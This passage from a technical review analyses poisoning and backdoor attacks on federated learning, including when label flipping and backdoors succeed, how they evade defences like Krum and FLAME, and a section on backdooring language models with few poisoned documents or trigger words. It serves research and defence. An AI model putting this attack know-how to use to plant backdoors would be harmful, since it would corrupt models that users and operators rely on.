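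Cao and colleagues tested root datasets skewed towards one class, and a moderate imbalance did little harm. The test used MNIST with non-IID clients, 20% of them flipping labels. The error rate was 5% with a balanced root dataset, 8% when 40% of the root images showed the same digit, 25% when 80% did, and 89% when all of them did. In that last case, the error rate was 80% even without an attack.

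*Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) addresses missing classes with BR-DRAG, another defence that uses a root dataset. Even with three classes removed from that dataset, BR-DRAG reportedly outperformed FLTrust with a complete root dataset.

Even a balanced root dataset can be a poor reference if the honest clients differ greatly from one another. In *FoggyTrust*, Rassou and Gonzalez (2026) trained a classifier on wildlife photographs from a semi-desert, a savanna and a grassland. Plain FedAvg was more accurate than FLTrust in three settings: no attack, label flipping, and an attack that altered the updates directly. In the third, FLTrust's accuracy fell from 63.83% to 42.97%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, FedAvg also did slightly better under label flipping (89.43% against 88.13%), though Rassou and Gonzalez caution that gaps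 of this size may partly be noise.

They propose sorting clients into groups with similar data and giving each group its own root dataset. With this change, accuracy on the wildlife photographs fell only from 64.55% to 60.29% under the attack on the updates. But every group needs enough clean data. With ten groups of MNIST clients, accuracy without an attack was 96.27% when each group had 100 root images, but 78.82% when the groups split 100 images among them.

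## Small and dissimilar datasets scatter the honest updates

Under FedAvg, a handful of poisoned samples usually does no more harm in a small client's dataset than in a large one's, even though it makes up a larger share of the small dataset. But small datasets make honest updates noisier, which makes a poisoned update harder to distinguish from them.

### Fifty poisoned samples in a small or a large client

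Suppose a federation holds 100,000 samples and an attacker corrupts 50 of them at one client. If each client takes a single gradient step over all its data, the poisoned samples' weight in the averaged update is their share of the client's data times the client's share of the total weight.

| Samples at the client | Poisoned share of its data | Weight share | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
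| 10,000 | 0.5% | 10% | 0.05% |

When the server weights each client by its number of samples, the client's size cancels out of the poisoned samples' influence on the global model. Weighting all clients equally removes this protection, and the 50 poisoned samples then have 100 times as much influence in the small client as in the large one.

Taking several local steps also upsets the balance, but in favour of the large client, which takes more of them. *FedShuffle* (2022) shows that when all clients make the same number of passes over their data at a small learning rate, each client is in effect weighted by the square of its dataset size. The same 50 samples could therefore have up to 100 times more influence in the large client than in the small one.

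Concentrating poison also has diminishing returns. In a simple model, clients train only a final linear layer, each until it fits its own data. Averaging the layers then averages the clients' log-odds for the false label, where the log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If a clean client gives the false label a probability of 0.1%, its log-odds are −6.9. Poisoning 2% of its data raises the log-odds by 3.1, while poisoning 10% raises them by only 4.7.

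This rough model puts three of Zhao and colleagues' backdoor tests on ten-client language models in the right order:

| Where the poison is | Share of all data | Predicted rise in averaged log-odds | Measured attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of one client's data | 1% | 0.5 | Below 1% |
| 10% of four clients' data | 4% | 1.9 | Above 60% |
| 2% of every client's data | 2% | 3.1 | Above 70% |

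For the 50 samples above, the model predicts a rise of 0.007 if they are in the small client and 0.18 if they are in the large one. An attacker with a fixed number of false labels would do better to put them in the large client, or to spread them out.

Spreading poisoned data across most clients also defeats defences that look for unusual clients. Zhao and colleagues tested Krum and FreqFed, a filter that analyses the frequencies in each update. Both kept the attack success rate close to zero while fewer than half the clients held poisoned data, but failed once most clients did, because poisoned updates were then the norm.

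The one exception is that a small client can do a lot of damage if it holds most of the examples of a class that few others hold, as Perifanis and Pavlidis showed in their sketch federation.

### Overfitting and drift

When the server fixes the number of local steps rather than the number of passes over the data, small clients reuse their data heavily. A hundred steps in batches of ten is 50 passes over a dataset of 20 samples, but only half a pass over one of 2,000. The small client's model therefore learns the peculiarities of its 20 samples. *Enhancing the Performance of Global Model* (2025), which varied training from 3 to 15 passes per round, reports that local models tend to overfit their own data distribution as the number of passes increases.

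Drift is the distance between a client's model and the global model it received. *Who Trains Matters* (2026) proves that after $k$ steps at a sufficiently small learning rate $\eta$, the expected squared drift is at most

$$16\,\eta^2\,(k^2 G^2 + k\,\sigma^2),$$

where $G^2$ is the expected squared length of the client's gradient at the start and $\sigma^2$ is the noise from using small batches. If the client takes four times as many steps, the part of the distance due to its own gradient can grow fourfold and the part due to noise can double. Dataset size enters only through the number of steps, so a small client that makes a fixed number of passes may well drift less than a large one.

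*Federated Learning with Sample-level Client Drift Mitigation* (2025) found that samples with a high loss cause more drift in a client's model. Mislabelled samples usually have a high loss, but so do an honest hospital's rare cases, and a server that sees only the drift can't distinguish the two. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) found that, with the total number of passes held constant, the model's features changed more at each averaging step when clients trained longer between averages.

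In *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, Lachnit and Karame (2025) found that longer local training by honest clients made backdoor attacks less successful under plain FedAvg. In their main experiment, 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Four backdoor attacks each ran for 200 rounds, starting when the model had nearly converged. When the honest clients made 20 passes over their data per round instead of 2, the best success rate that attackers could reach by adjusting their own settings fell by 13, 27, 35 and 62 percentage points. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 3 points for three of the attacks and by up to 6.3 for the fourth.

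The likely reason is that honest clients who take more steps send larger updates, which outweigh the backdoor and help to undo it in later rounds. Smaller batches, which also mean more steps, had a similar effect in most cases. By the same logic, honest clients with little data would take few steps and counter the backdoor less, so small datasets could raise the risk. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment varied the number of passes and the batch size but not the datasets, and ten passes over 50 samples are not equivalent to one pass over 500. In a regression, the honest clients' choices of settings accounted for only 19% of the variation in attack success during the attack.

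The same long training may weaken defences that filter updates. *BackDFL* (2026) tested backdoors in federations with no central server, where clients exchange models with their neighbours. With more local passes, honest updates became larger and more varied, so it was harder to decide which ones to accept, and a filter called FLAME became noticeably worse at stopping the attack. Lachnit and Karame still found gains when they combined well-chosen settings with defences, but those settings changed several things at once.

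In *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (2025), the number of training passes hardly mattered. The measured impact of the attack stayed between 50.6 and 57.9 for 2 to 10 passes, with no steady trend. Clients sent rankings of the model's parameters instead of numerical updates. A ranking has no size, so longer training can't give a client more influence. This fits the explanation for Lachnit and Karame's result.

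*FedPoisonTTP* (2025) comes closest to varying the amount of data directly. Ten clients adapted an already trained model to new images as they arrived. Five were malicious and poisoned half of each of their batches. The attack did more damage as the batch shrank from 200 images to 10. The paper attributes this to larger batches diluting the poison, but the poisoned share was the same at every batch size. The number of rounds, however, rose from 75 to 1,500 as the batches shrank, which gave the attackers 20 times as many chances to interfere.

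### How far apart honest updates are

Small datasets have a clearer effect on the distance between honest updates. A short calculation about averages gives Yi and colleagues' bound on that distance, which is the basis of their FedRA defence.

Suppose all honest samples come from one distribution and each client sends a single gradient, averaged over its $q_i$ samples. For parameter $k$, let $\sigma_k$ be the standard deviation of the gradient from one sample to the next. Averaging over $q_i$ samples reduces the variance to $\sigma_k^2/q_i$. The difference between two independent clients has the sum of their variances, so over all parameters the expected squared distance is

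$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g_i-g_j\|_2^2 = \frac{q_i+q_j}{q_i q_j}\sum_k \sigma_k^2 .$$

Yi and colleagues' lemma limits the sum of the absolute differences to a multiple of the square root of the same fraction:

| Sample counts of the two clients | Square root of the fraction |
|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 0.316 |
| 20 and 2,000 | 0.225 |
| 2,000 and 2,000 | 0.032 |

Both the bound and the typical distance are ten times as large for two clients with 20 samples as for two with 2,000. When one client has far fewer samples than the other, it accounts for nearly all of the distance.

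Suppose that poisoning shifts one parameter of an update by 0.2 and $\sigma_k$ is 1 for that parameter. Honest clients with 2,000 samples each typically differ from one another by 0.03, so the poisoned value stands out. With 20 samples each, they typically differ by 0.32, so a shift of 0.2 looks ordinary.

This scatter doesn't affect plain averaging. The noise in the weighted average is about 0.003 in this example, whether the 100,000 samples belong to 50 clients or to 5,000. The scatter does weaken rules that must choose which clients or values to trust, and this weakness appears as $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$ in the limit that Yin and colleagues proved.

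Yi and colleagues also tested an attack whose updates were designed to stay within the honest spread. In their IID CIFAR-10 federation, where clients held 16 images on average, Multi-Krum's final accuracy was 21.44% when a tenth of the clients used this attack, compared with 51.71% when the same fraction flipped labels. FedRA's accuracy against the attack was 64.58% when the colluders did not inflate their counts. These results fit the explanation, but the experiments had no comparison group with larger datasets, so they don't measure how much of the damage came from small datasets.

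In *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026), accuracy under attack tended to fall as the number of clients rose from 100 to 300, especially on Fashion-MNIST. Dividing the same images among three times as many clients increases the typical distance between honest updates by a factor of 1.7. But the paper notes that spreading the data slowed training, which could lower accuracy even without an attack.

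### When clients hold different classes

Larger datasets reduce sampling noise, but they don't make a children's hospital resemble a geriatric one. If honest clients $i$ and $j$ have different expected gradients $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$, and the noise per sample is the same, the squared distance gains a term that does not depend on their sample counts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g_i-g_j\|_2^2 = \|\mu_i-\mu_j\|_2^2 + \frac{q_i+q_j}{q_i q_j}\sum_k\sigma_k^2 .$$

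If the expected gradients in the one-parameter example differ by 0.3, the typical distance is 0.44 between clients with 20 samples and 0.30 between clients with 2,000. The tenfold difference shrinks to a factor of about 1.5, and a shift of 0.2 is hard to spot in either federation.

Small datasets can look dissimilar even when the clients draw from the same population. With ten equally common classes, a client with 20 samples has a 12% chance of missing any given class and will miss 1.2 classes on average. The lemma already covers this sampling noise. If a client has no 7s, the server can't determine whether this is due to chance or a lasting feature of the client, and collecting more data fixes the gap only if it is due to chance.

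Scattered updates also add up to a shorter vector than aligned ones. Suppose 100 clients have equal weights and updates of length 1. If the 90 honest updates are at right angles to one another, together they contribute a vector of length $\sqrt{90}/100$, about 0.095, to the average. Ten malicious updates pointing in the same direction contribute one of length 0.10, which is slightly longer. This is an extreme case, because honest updates usually have some direction in common, particularly early in training.

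CollaPois, a 2025 backdoor attack, exploits the scatter among honest updates. It is a form of model poisoning in which the compromised clients coordinate their updates. *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats*, a paper on e-health, cites it as an example of how differences between clients can conceal an attack. In one test of CollaPois, 3,400 clients held about 805,000 handwritten characters from FEMNIST, or 237 each on average, and the attacker controlled between 0.1% and 1% of the clients.

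The most informative results concern individual honest clients. The analysis ranked them by the sum of their accuracy on clean inputs and the attack success rate on their own test data, then compared their mix of labels with that of the compromised clients:

| Honest clients, by rank | Similarity to compromised clients' labels | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.95 | 98.49% |
| Rest of the top 25% | 0.91 | 67.11% |
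| Rest of the top 50% | 0.90 | 58.21% |
| Bottom 50% | 0.85 | 31.60% |

The backdoor worked most often on the honest clients whose data most resembled the compromised clients' data. An average over the whole federation would hide this, since the same backdoor can work on a third of one client's inputs and nearly all of another's. This is probably because similar data produce similar gradients, so these clients' own training pushes the model away from the backdoor less.

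Attack success decreases down the table partly because it made up half of the ranking score. The ranking does not account for the link with similarity, but differences in similarity between 0.85 and 0.95 are hard to interpret because the measure depends on the order of the classes. It is the cosine similarity between running totals of the label counts. Against an even mix of ten classes, a client that held only the first class would score 0.89, and one that held only the last would score 0.51.

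Dissimilar data made less difference to the average attack success rate, which was 83.33% with the most uneven data and 79.89% with nearly even data. Dissimilar data can even hinder ordinary data poisoning, because clients that train on poisoned versions of their own varied data send updates as scattered as the honest ones. This weakened the attack in the CollaPois tests. Scattered honest updates mainly help attackers who control the clients' software and can point all their updates in the same direction.

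### Varying the class mix from uneven to nearly identical

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025) varied the class mix across a much wider range in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*. Under local differential privacy, each client adds random noise before sending its update, so even the server never sees the true update. The attacks were model poisoning, and the basic averaging rule weighted all 20 clients equally, regardless of sample count.

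They divided the MNIST digits among clients with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random shares that add up to one. For each digit, a separate draw sets the fraction of images each client gets. A single parameter, here called $a$, controls how even the shares are. The last column below is the standard deviation of a client's share as a percentage of an equal share.

| $a$ | Typical deviation from an equal share |
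|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 500 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

Assigning the images to clients at random would produce a deviation of about 6%, so at values of 500 and above the clients were more alike than a random split would make them. Most of the range from 1 to a million therefore produces federations that are IID for practical purposes.

With Multi-Krum as the aggregation rule, two compromised clients were enough to stop the model from converging at values of 1, 10 and 100 under two of the three privacy protocols. Under the third, it took three. Multi-Krum held up well at higher values, where the data were close to IID. This difference is surprising because the split at 100 is similar to those at higher values. However, Wang, Tong and colleagues had chosen the number of compromised clients from the tipping points in earlier tests, and near a tipping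 point a small change in the data can decide the outcome. The results support the claim that dissimilar data hurt Multi-Krum, but they don't reliably show by how much.

The trimmed mean, by contrast, did better at 1 than at 100. Under one protocol, three compromised clients lowered accuracy by only about 10% at 1 and 10. The proposed explanation is that compromised clients with very uneven data produce uneven updates, which a robust rule is more likely to exclude. This is a plausible reason for the trimmed mean's resilience, since excluding malicious updates protects the model.

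It does not explain why Multi-Krum failed on the same data. This may be because the two rules exclude different things. The trimmed mean dropped the five highest and five lowest values of each parameter, so it could discard the extreme parts of an update and keep the rest. Multi-Krum kept ten whole updates, and it may have selected the colluders' updates because they were more alike than the honest ones, as in Fung and colleagues' test with one digit per client. If both compromised clients were among the ten, their share of the average would have doubled from 10% to 20%.

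The privacy noise also tests the effect of scatter, because it pushes honest updates apart without changing anyone's data. With a moderate amount of noise, compromising 10% of the clients did noticeable damage under Multi-Krum. With the most noise, compromising 5% to 10% allowed attacks that Wang, Tong and colleagues call highly effective under two of the protocols, even with robust aggregation. These results fit the distance argument, although heavy noise also makes the model harder to train.

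### Hospitals

Small medical datasets are likely to be dissimilar as well, so their honest updates would scatter for both reasons. *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer* (2025) describes a federation of hospitals that trained a model on CT scans of the heart. The data varied widely even within one hospital, and sites preferred different fields of view and image spacing. A network of small clinics with similar patients would be a good place to separate the effect of size from that of dissimilarity, but real hospital data may not be that uniform.

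Backdoors work on medical images. *Secure yet fragile* (2026) reports attack success rates under FedAvg of 99.93% on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, and 100% on TissueMNIST, a set of kidney cell images. FedPer, a method that keeps part of each client's model local, held the rate to 0.00% on a set of abdominal CT images but remained highly vulnerable on TissueMNIST. The tests used standardised benchmark images and compared datasets, training methods and attack strengths, so they can't show whether an attack is easier through a clinic with 20 patients than through a hospital with 2,000.

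## Targeted label flipping by a colluding minority

When all clients have the same amount of similar data, an attacker can't benefit from having a larger or more unusual dataset, and the damage depends on how many clients are malicious. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues ran an early and fairly thorough experiment under these conditions.

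In the experiments, 50 clients each held an equal, random share of the training images from either CIFAR-10 (50,000 photographs) or Fashion-MNIST (60,000 clothing pictures). The server took a plain average, which matches FedAvg's weighting when shares are equal. In each of 200 rounds, it picked five clients, and each made one pass over its data. Malicious clients relabeled all their images of one source class as a target class and otherwise trained normally.

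The main measure was the recall of the source class, the percentage of its test images that the final model classified correctly. The last three columns show by how many percentage points the attack reduced recall, averaged over ten runs, for three of the six class pairs.

| Malicious clients | Dogs relabelled (approx.) | Share of all CIFAR-10 images | Dog → cat | Trouser → dress | Shirt → T-shirt |
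|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2%) | 100 | 0.2% | 0 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| 2 (4%) | 200 | 0.4% | 3.2 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 5 (10%) | 500 | 1% | 7.9 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| 10 (20%) | 1,000 | 2% | 25.4 | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| 15 (30%) | 1,500 | 3% | 49.5 | 40.3 | 19.9 |
| 20 (40%) | 2,000 | 4% | 69.2 | 45.4 | 39.0 |
| 25 (50%) | 2,500 | 5% | 69.2 | 42.0 | 43.4 |

With 20 malicious clients, the model no longer recognised any dogs, yet its accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. The drop in dog recall alone would have lowered accuracy by 6.9 points, so the model must have improved on other classes, most likely cats, since a model that never predicts "dog" can't mistake a cat for one. With five malicious clients, the changes in recall that Tolpegin and colleagues report imply a fall in accuracy of only about 0.3 points, which an operator could easily overlook.

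The researchers had expected the attack to work best on classes that the model already confused. Without an attack, the model classified 200 dogs as cats but only 16 airplanes as birds, yet flipping airplane labels to bird often did more damage than flipping dog labels to cat. I would not draw strong conclusions from the ranking of pairs.

For the airplane attack with 10% malicious clients, two ten-run averages differ by 3.9 points (losses of 10.2 and 6.3), so differences of a few points between pairs may be noise.

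### How a minority of labels can win

In this federation, clients with 40% of the weight also held 40% of the dogs. Three in five dogs therefore kept their correct label, and by the pooled-loss argument the correct label should have won. (In the sketch federation, even a class share of 64% moved only about an eighth of the circles.)

The likely reason is that FedAvg averages models rather than labels. A malicious client has no image labelled "dog", so its training pushes the dog output down on every input. In the rough log-odds model from the previous section, suppose that on a typical photograph of a dog, an honest client's model gives "dog" a probability of 88% against "cat", which is a log-odds of 2, while a malicious client's model gives it 1.8%, a log-odds of −4. The malicious log-odds are larger in magnitude, so two malicious models can outweigh three honest ones. Their average is 0.6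 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, and the global model predicts "cat".

### The last rounds matter most

Tolpegin and colleagues also limited the attack to part of training. When malicious clients took part only before round 75, recall dropped while they were present, recovered soon afterwards and ended about where it would have without an attack. A few CIFAR-10 runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds to recover.

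When malicious clients took part only from round 75 onwards, recall swung sharply between rounds. It could fall by 40 to 60 points when a round had three or four more malicious clients than the one before, and rise by as much when their number dropped again.

The model recovers because honest clients still hold correctly labelled images of the source class. After a poisoned round, the global model misclassifies those images, so they produce a high loss and large gradients. A single pass over the honest clients' data can then undo much of the damage.

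With five malicious clients among 50, about 58% of rounds include none of them. The recall of the final model depended heavily on whether the last round was one of these:

| Attack | Recall, malicious client in last round | Recall, honest last round |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane → bird | 73.9% | 82.5% |
| Automobile → truck | 77.3% | 89.4% |
| Dog → cat | 57.5% | 73.1% |
| Trouser → dress | 84.3% | 96.3% |
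| Coat → shirt | 51.5% | 89.6% |
| Shirt → T-shirt | 49.8% | 73.2% |

The average gap is 18.3 points. If 42% of runs end with a malicious client in the last round and the others lose nothing, the average loss should be about 7.7 points. The measured average for the six pairs was 6.6 points, so the selection of clients in the last round could account for all the damage at this level. An operator could therefore protect the model by using only trusted clients in the last few rounds. In a cross-silo federation where the same ten hospitals take part in every round, chance never leaves out a malicious one.

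Malicious clients may also take part out of proportion to their number if the attacker keeps its phones plugged in and on wi-fi. Tolpegin and colleagues simulated this by giving each place in a round a 60% to 90% chance of going to a malicious client. When at least 10% of clients were malicious, the loss of recall, averaged over the last 125 rounds, could exceed 20 points. With only one or two malicious clients, higher availability made little difference because they could not fill a round of five clients.

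Backdoors can fade more slowly, because honest clients have no samples with the trigger and so correct the model only indirectly. In *BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) let 10% of clients attack an already trained model for 300 rounds, then continued with honest training for another 300. Their server weighted all clients equally. After the attack ended, the success rate of a backdoor with a fixed pixel pattern stayed above 50% for 263 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 48 rounds on FEMNIST.

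The server can change this by multiplying the average update by its own learning rate, which is 1 in plain FedAvg. Dao and colleagues found that a low rate made the backdoor slower to take hold but also slower to fade, and they recommend 0.4 to 0.6 as a compromise.

### Finding the attackers in the updates

A classifier's final layer has one output node per class, and relabelling dogs leaves a clear mark on the parameters that feed the dog node. Tolpegin and colleagues base their detection method on this:

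1. The server picks a class that someone may be attacking.
2. From each client's update in each round, it extracts only the parameters connected to that class's output node.
3. It puts these parameters on a common scale and applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the updates differ most.
4. It plots every update as a point along the top two directions.

When between 2% and 20% of clients were malicious, their updates formed clusters visibly separate from those of honest clients on both datasets. At 2% there was only one malicious client, but the plot combined 190 rounds, and that client would have taken part in about 19 of them.

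Unlike FLTrust, the method needs no clean dataset. It does need individual updates from many rounds, and secure aggregation hides those updates. A server that doesn't know which class is under attack must repeat the analysis for every class. The method's output is a plot, so someone still has to decide which cluster is malicious.

Tolpegin and colleagues tested the method only on IID data and left non-IID data to future work, so their results probably overstate how well it works. When data is non-IID, an honest client may have no images labelled "dog" because it has no dog images, and it will then push the dog output down just as an attacker does.

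Backdoors have been hard for later detectors to catch, even when the detectors examine whole updates. In Dao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests against the fixed pixel pattern, the FLAME filter caught only 11.5% of malicious updates. Multi-Krum caught 83%, but the server had given it the exact number of malicious updates in each round.

### A rare group needs few false labels

Each class in Tolpegin and colleagues' tests made up a tenth of the data, so making the model stop recognising dogs took about 2,000 false labels. Attacking a smaller group takes far fewer. Suppose a federation holds 100,000 samples, including 200 honest samples from a rare group, such as patients with an uncommon disease. If colluding clients contribute 300 mislabelled samples from the same group, those samples make up 0.3% of the data but 60% of the group.

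By the pooled-loss argument, a model that can recognise the group and fits the data fully will assign a probability of 60% to the false label for the group's members, and so misclassify them. If the group makes up 0.2% of the test data, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.2 percentage points. An indiscriminate attack is harder because it has to overcome honest labels in every class.

The 60% is an average over many rounds, and the share in individual rounds can be very different. Suppose the federation consists of 1,000 phones with 100 samples each, three of them hold all the false labels, and the server picks 50 phones per round. At least one of the three takes part in only 14% of rounds. If the 200 honest samples are on 200 different phones, about ten of those phones take part in a typical round. Training on the honest labels can therefore repair the damage over many rounds, and the outcome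 again depends partly on which phones take part near the end of training.

### Inputs that hardly anyone holds

At the extreme, the honest clients have no examples of the group. Wang and colleagues call such inputs edge cases, meaning that a model would normally classify them correctly but they are very unlikely to appear in the training or test data. In one task, they labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. Their other tasks included labelling 7s from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records as 1s, and positive tweets about a Greek film director as negative.

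Earlier studies had found that data poisoning alone did little in federated learning, because the average includes so many models from honest clients. Wang and colleagues showed that it can work if it targets inputs that are rare enough. It was enough for 0.5% to 1% of all clients to be malicious. The backdoor took longer to appear when the attackers took part less often, but it still appeared if training ran long enough. Smaller networks were harder to attack than larger ones, but somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs.

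Robust rules can harm honest clients with rare data. In one test, Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients some of the Southwest photographs with correct labels. Krum never selected any of the ten or the attacker. In another test, one honest client among 90 had 588 extra, correctly labelled photographs of a different airline's planes. Krum blocked the backdoor, but it also excluded this client, and the global model did poorly on that airline's planes. Without a defence, the model learned from both the honest client and the attacker.

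Krum does not always stop the attack, either. Dao and colleagues measured these average attack success rates over the last 30 rounds of an attack:

| Dataset | Backdoor | FedAvg with equal weights | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel pattern | 58.2% | 5.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Edge cases | 46.6% | 32.5% |
| FEMNIST | Pixel pattern | 65.2% | 0.2% |
| FEMNIST | Edge cases | 91.6% | 96.5% |

On FEMNIST, Krum almost eliminated the pixel backdoor but did nothing against the edge-case backdoor, perhaps because unusual handwriting produces updates much like honest writers' updates. The edge-case backdoor also lasted longer there, staying above 50% for 198 rounds after the attack ended. On CIFAR-10 it barely reached 50%. In these tests, 10% of clients were malicious, far more than Wang and colleagues needed.

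### Number or fraction

The effect of label flipping depends on the fraction of similar samples that carry the false label, because correct labels on similar samples counteract the false ones. Adding 1,000 honest samples from the rare group would cut the attacker's share of that group from 60% to 20%, while adding 1,000 dissimilar samples would hardly help.

For backdoors, the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data. In an October 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size tested. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger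 was present, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples barely changed how many poisoned samples the backdoor needed.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports that, with the poisoned percentage held constant, the attack success rate fell as the training set shrank. A model can memorise a few poisoned samples without learning a rule that works on new inputs.

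Both studies trained models centrally, and their results may not carry over to FedAvg. In central training, more clean data usually means more training steps, and each step on poisoned data keeps its full size. In a federation, the effect of recruiting more honest clients depends on how many clients the server picks per round. If it still picks ten, a malicious client takes part less often but has as much weight as before when it does. If it picks more, the malicious client's share of the weight falls. A near-constant number of poisoned samples is therefore more likely to be enough if the server still picks ten.

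The order of the data also matters in centralized training. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned samples at the start of fine-tuning, later training on clean data reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero, much as rounds with only honest clients did in Tolpegin and colleagues' tests. During pretraining, however, clean data weakened the backdoor only slowly.

*Understanding Distributed Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* related attack success to the number of poisoned samples and the number of attackers, and the survey *Federated Learning* (2024) names the same two factors. Increasing them does not always help the attacker. *Navigation as Attackers Wish?* (2022) varied the two separately for AI agents that learn to navigate. For one of the two models tested, poisoning a larger fraction of the malicious clients' data did not improve the attack and made the agents worse at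 ordinary navigation. Ordinary performance also suffered with 20 or more malicious clients, and that drop would reveal the backdoor.

### Federated language models

Research on poisoned federated fine-tuning is recent, and *FedGraph* (2026) still describes it as underexplored. The most useful results come from Zhao and colleagues, who studied ten clients that were all honest but had collected some poisoned text. The clients fine-tuned small add-on modules for two 7-billion-parameter models over 100 rounds.

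When every client's data contained the same share of poisoned examples, the attack success rate levelled off near 95% once that share reached 6%, while accuracy on clean questions fell only slightly. The ordinary word "Firstly" was about as effective a trigger as nonsense strings. As more clients held poisoned data, each needed a smaller share of it for the attack to reach a 60% success rate.

These experiments varied the poisoned share of a fixed amount of data, so the number and fraction of poisoned samples rose together, and the results can't show which one matters. In centralized training, Souly and colleagues also found that poisoned samples were more effective when spread over more batches than when the same number was packed densely into fewer. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data.

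Removing poisoned samples before training is harder when each client has little data. In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with FedAvg's usual weights across ten clients, each with 10% of its data poisoned. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 91% to 99.8% of the time. Each client then ran GraCeFul, a filter designed for central training that groups samples by their gradients. It found only 47% to 79% of the poisoned samples, partly because each client had too few samples to form clear groups. On the Llama model, the attack still succeeded at least 86% of the time.

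ProtegoFed lets clients pool summaries of these groups through the server without sharing the samples. It found 92% to 100% of the poisoned samples and cut the attack success rate to almost zero. Honest clients can therefore solve this small-data problem together. A client that flips labels on purpose has no reason to run the filter, so a federation would also need a defence at the server.

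## Indiscriminate poisoning at phone scale, compared with targeted poisoning

In Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments, attackers clearly damaged the model's performance on a class once they controlled about a tenth of the clients. A tenth is five machines in a federation of 50 clients, but 100 million phones for Gboard, which has about a billion installations. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued that most poisoning research had ignored this difference in scale and so exaggerated the danger to real federations.

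Researchers from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google studied indiscriminate poisoning, which they consider highly relevant to commercial services because it affects every user and can go unnoticed for a long time. For example, an operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy has no reason to suspect an attack if it has never seen the model reach 85%. NIST's view that accuracy monitoring usually reveals such attacks probably holds best when the operator has an earlier, clean model for comparison.

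### How many phones an attacker could control

Earlier studies of indiscriminate attacks typically simulated 50 to 100 clients and let the attacker control 20% to 50% of them. Controlling a quarter of Gboard's installations would mean controlling 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a phone an attacker could fully control costs about $25, so 250 million would cost more than $6 billion. They add that anyone with such access could use it for bank fraud or ransomware instead.

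Data poisoning is easier than model poisoning, since the attacker only has to get false data onto the phone. The researchers set the realistic limit at 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. They based these limits on surveys and discussions among experts, not on counts of compromised phones. With a billion phones, 0.1% is still a million. The researchers also assume that the operator keeps fake clients out.

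### Rounds without a poisoned client

If a fraction $f$ of clients is poisoned and the server picks $n$ at random, the chance that a round contains no poisoned client is about $(1-f)^n$. With 0.1% poisoned and 50 picked, the chance is $0.999^{50}$, or 95%. The table applies this formula to the three simulated federations. Purchase is a set of shopping records in 100 classes.

| Dataset | Clients | Picked per round | Rounds | Poisoned clients at 0.1% | Rounds with none |
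|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 500 | 34 | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 | 1 | 97.5% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 500 | 5 | 97.5% |

On FEMNIST, about 24 of the 500 rounds include a poisoned client, so honest clients have an average of about 20 rounds to repair the damage before the next poisoned round.

Avent and colleagues' upper estimate for phones was 5,000 devices per round. At that size, more than 99% of rounds would include at least one poisoned phone. The average round would include five, but with equal weights they would hold only 0.1% of the total weight. Picking more clients therefore replaces rare, large disturbances with constant, small ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues varied the number of clients per round and saw no noticeable effect on data poisoning.

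### How much accuracy the attacks cost

The introduction to the paper gives these accuracies for plain averaging, in per cent:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The FEMNIST figures conflict with the results section, which starts from 82.3% and gives losses of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 points for model poisoning. The introduction has 2 and 10. Nothing in the text reconciles them, so the loss from data poisoning is best quoted as 2 to 5 points. (The Purchase baseline also varies, from 85.4% in the introduction to 81.2% in the description of the set-up.)

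Either figure supports the main claim, since earlier work had held that a single malicious client could stop plain averaging from converging. But a loss of 5 points is not trivial. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that indiscriminate attacks matter because a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% is significant for a commercial service.

Their measure also favours the defence. They compare the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, with and without the attack, so a model that collapses after a poisoned round and then recovers is still scored on its best round. An operator could achieve that accuracy by keeping the best version of the model, but would need clean test data to identify it.

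### More false data makes a larger update

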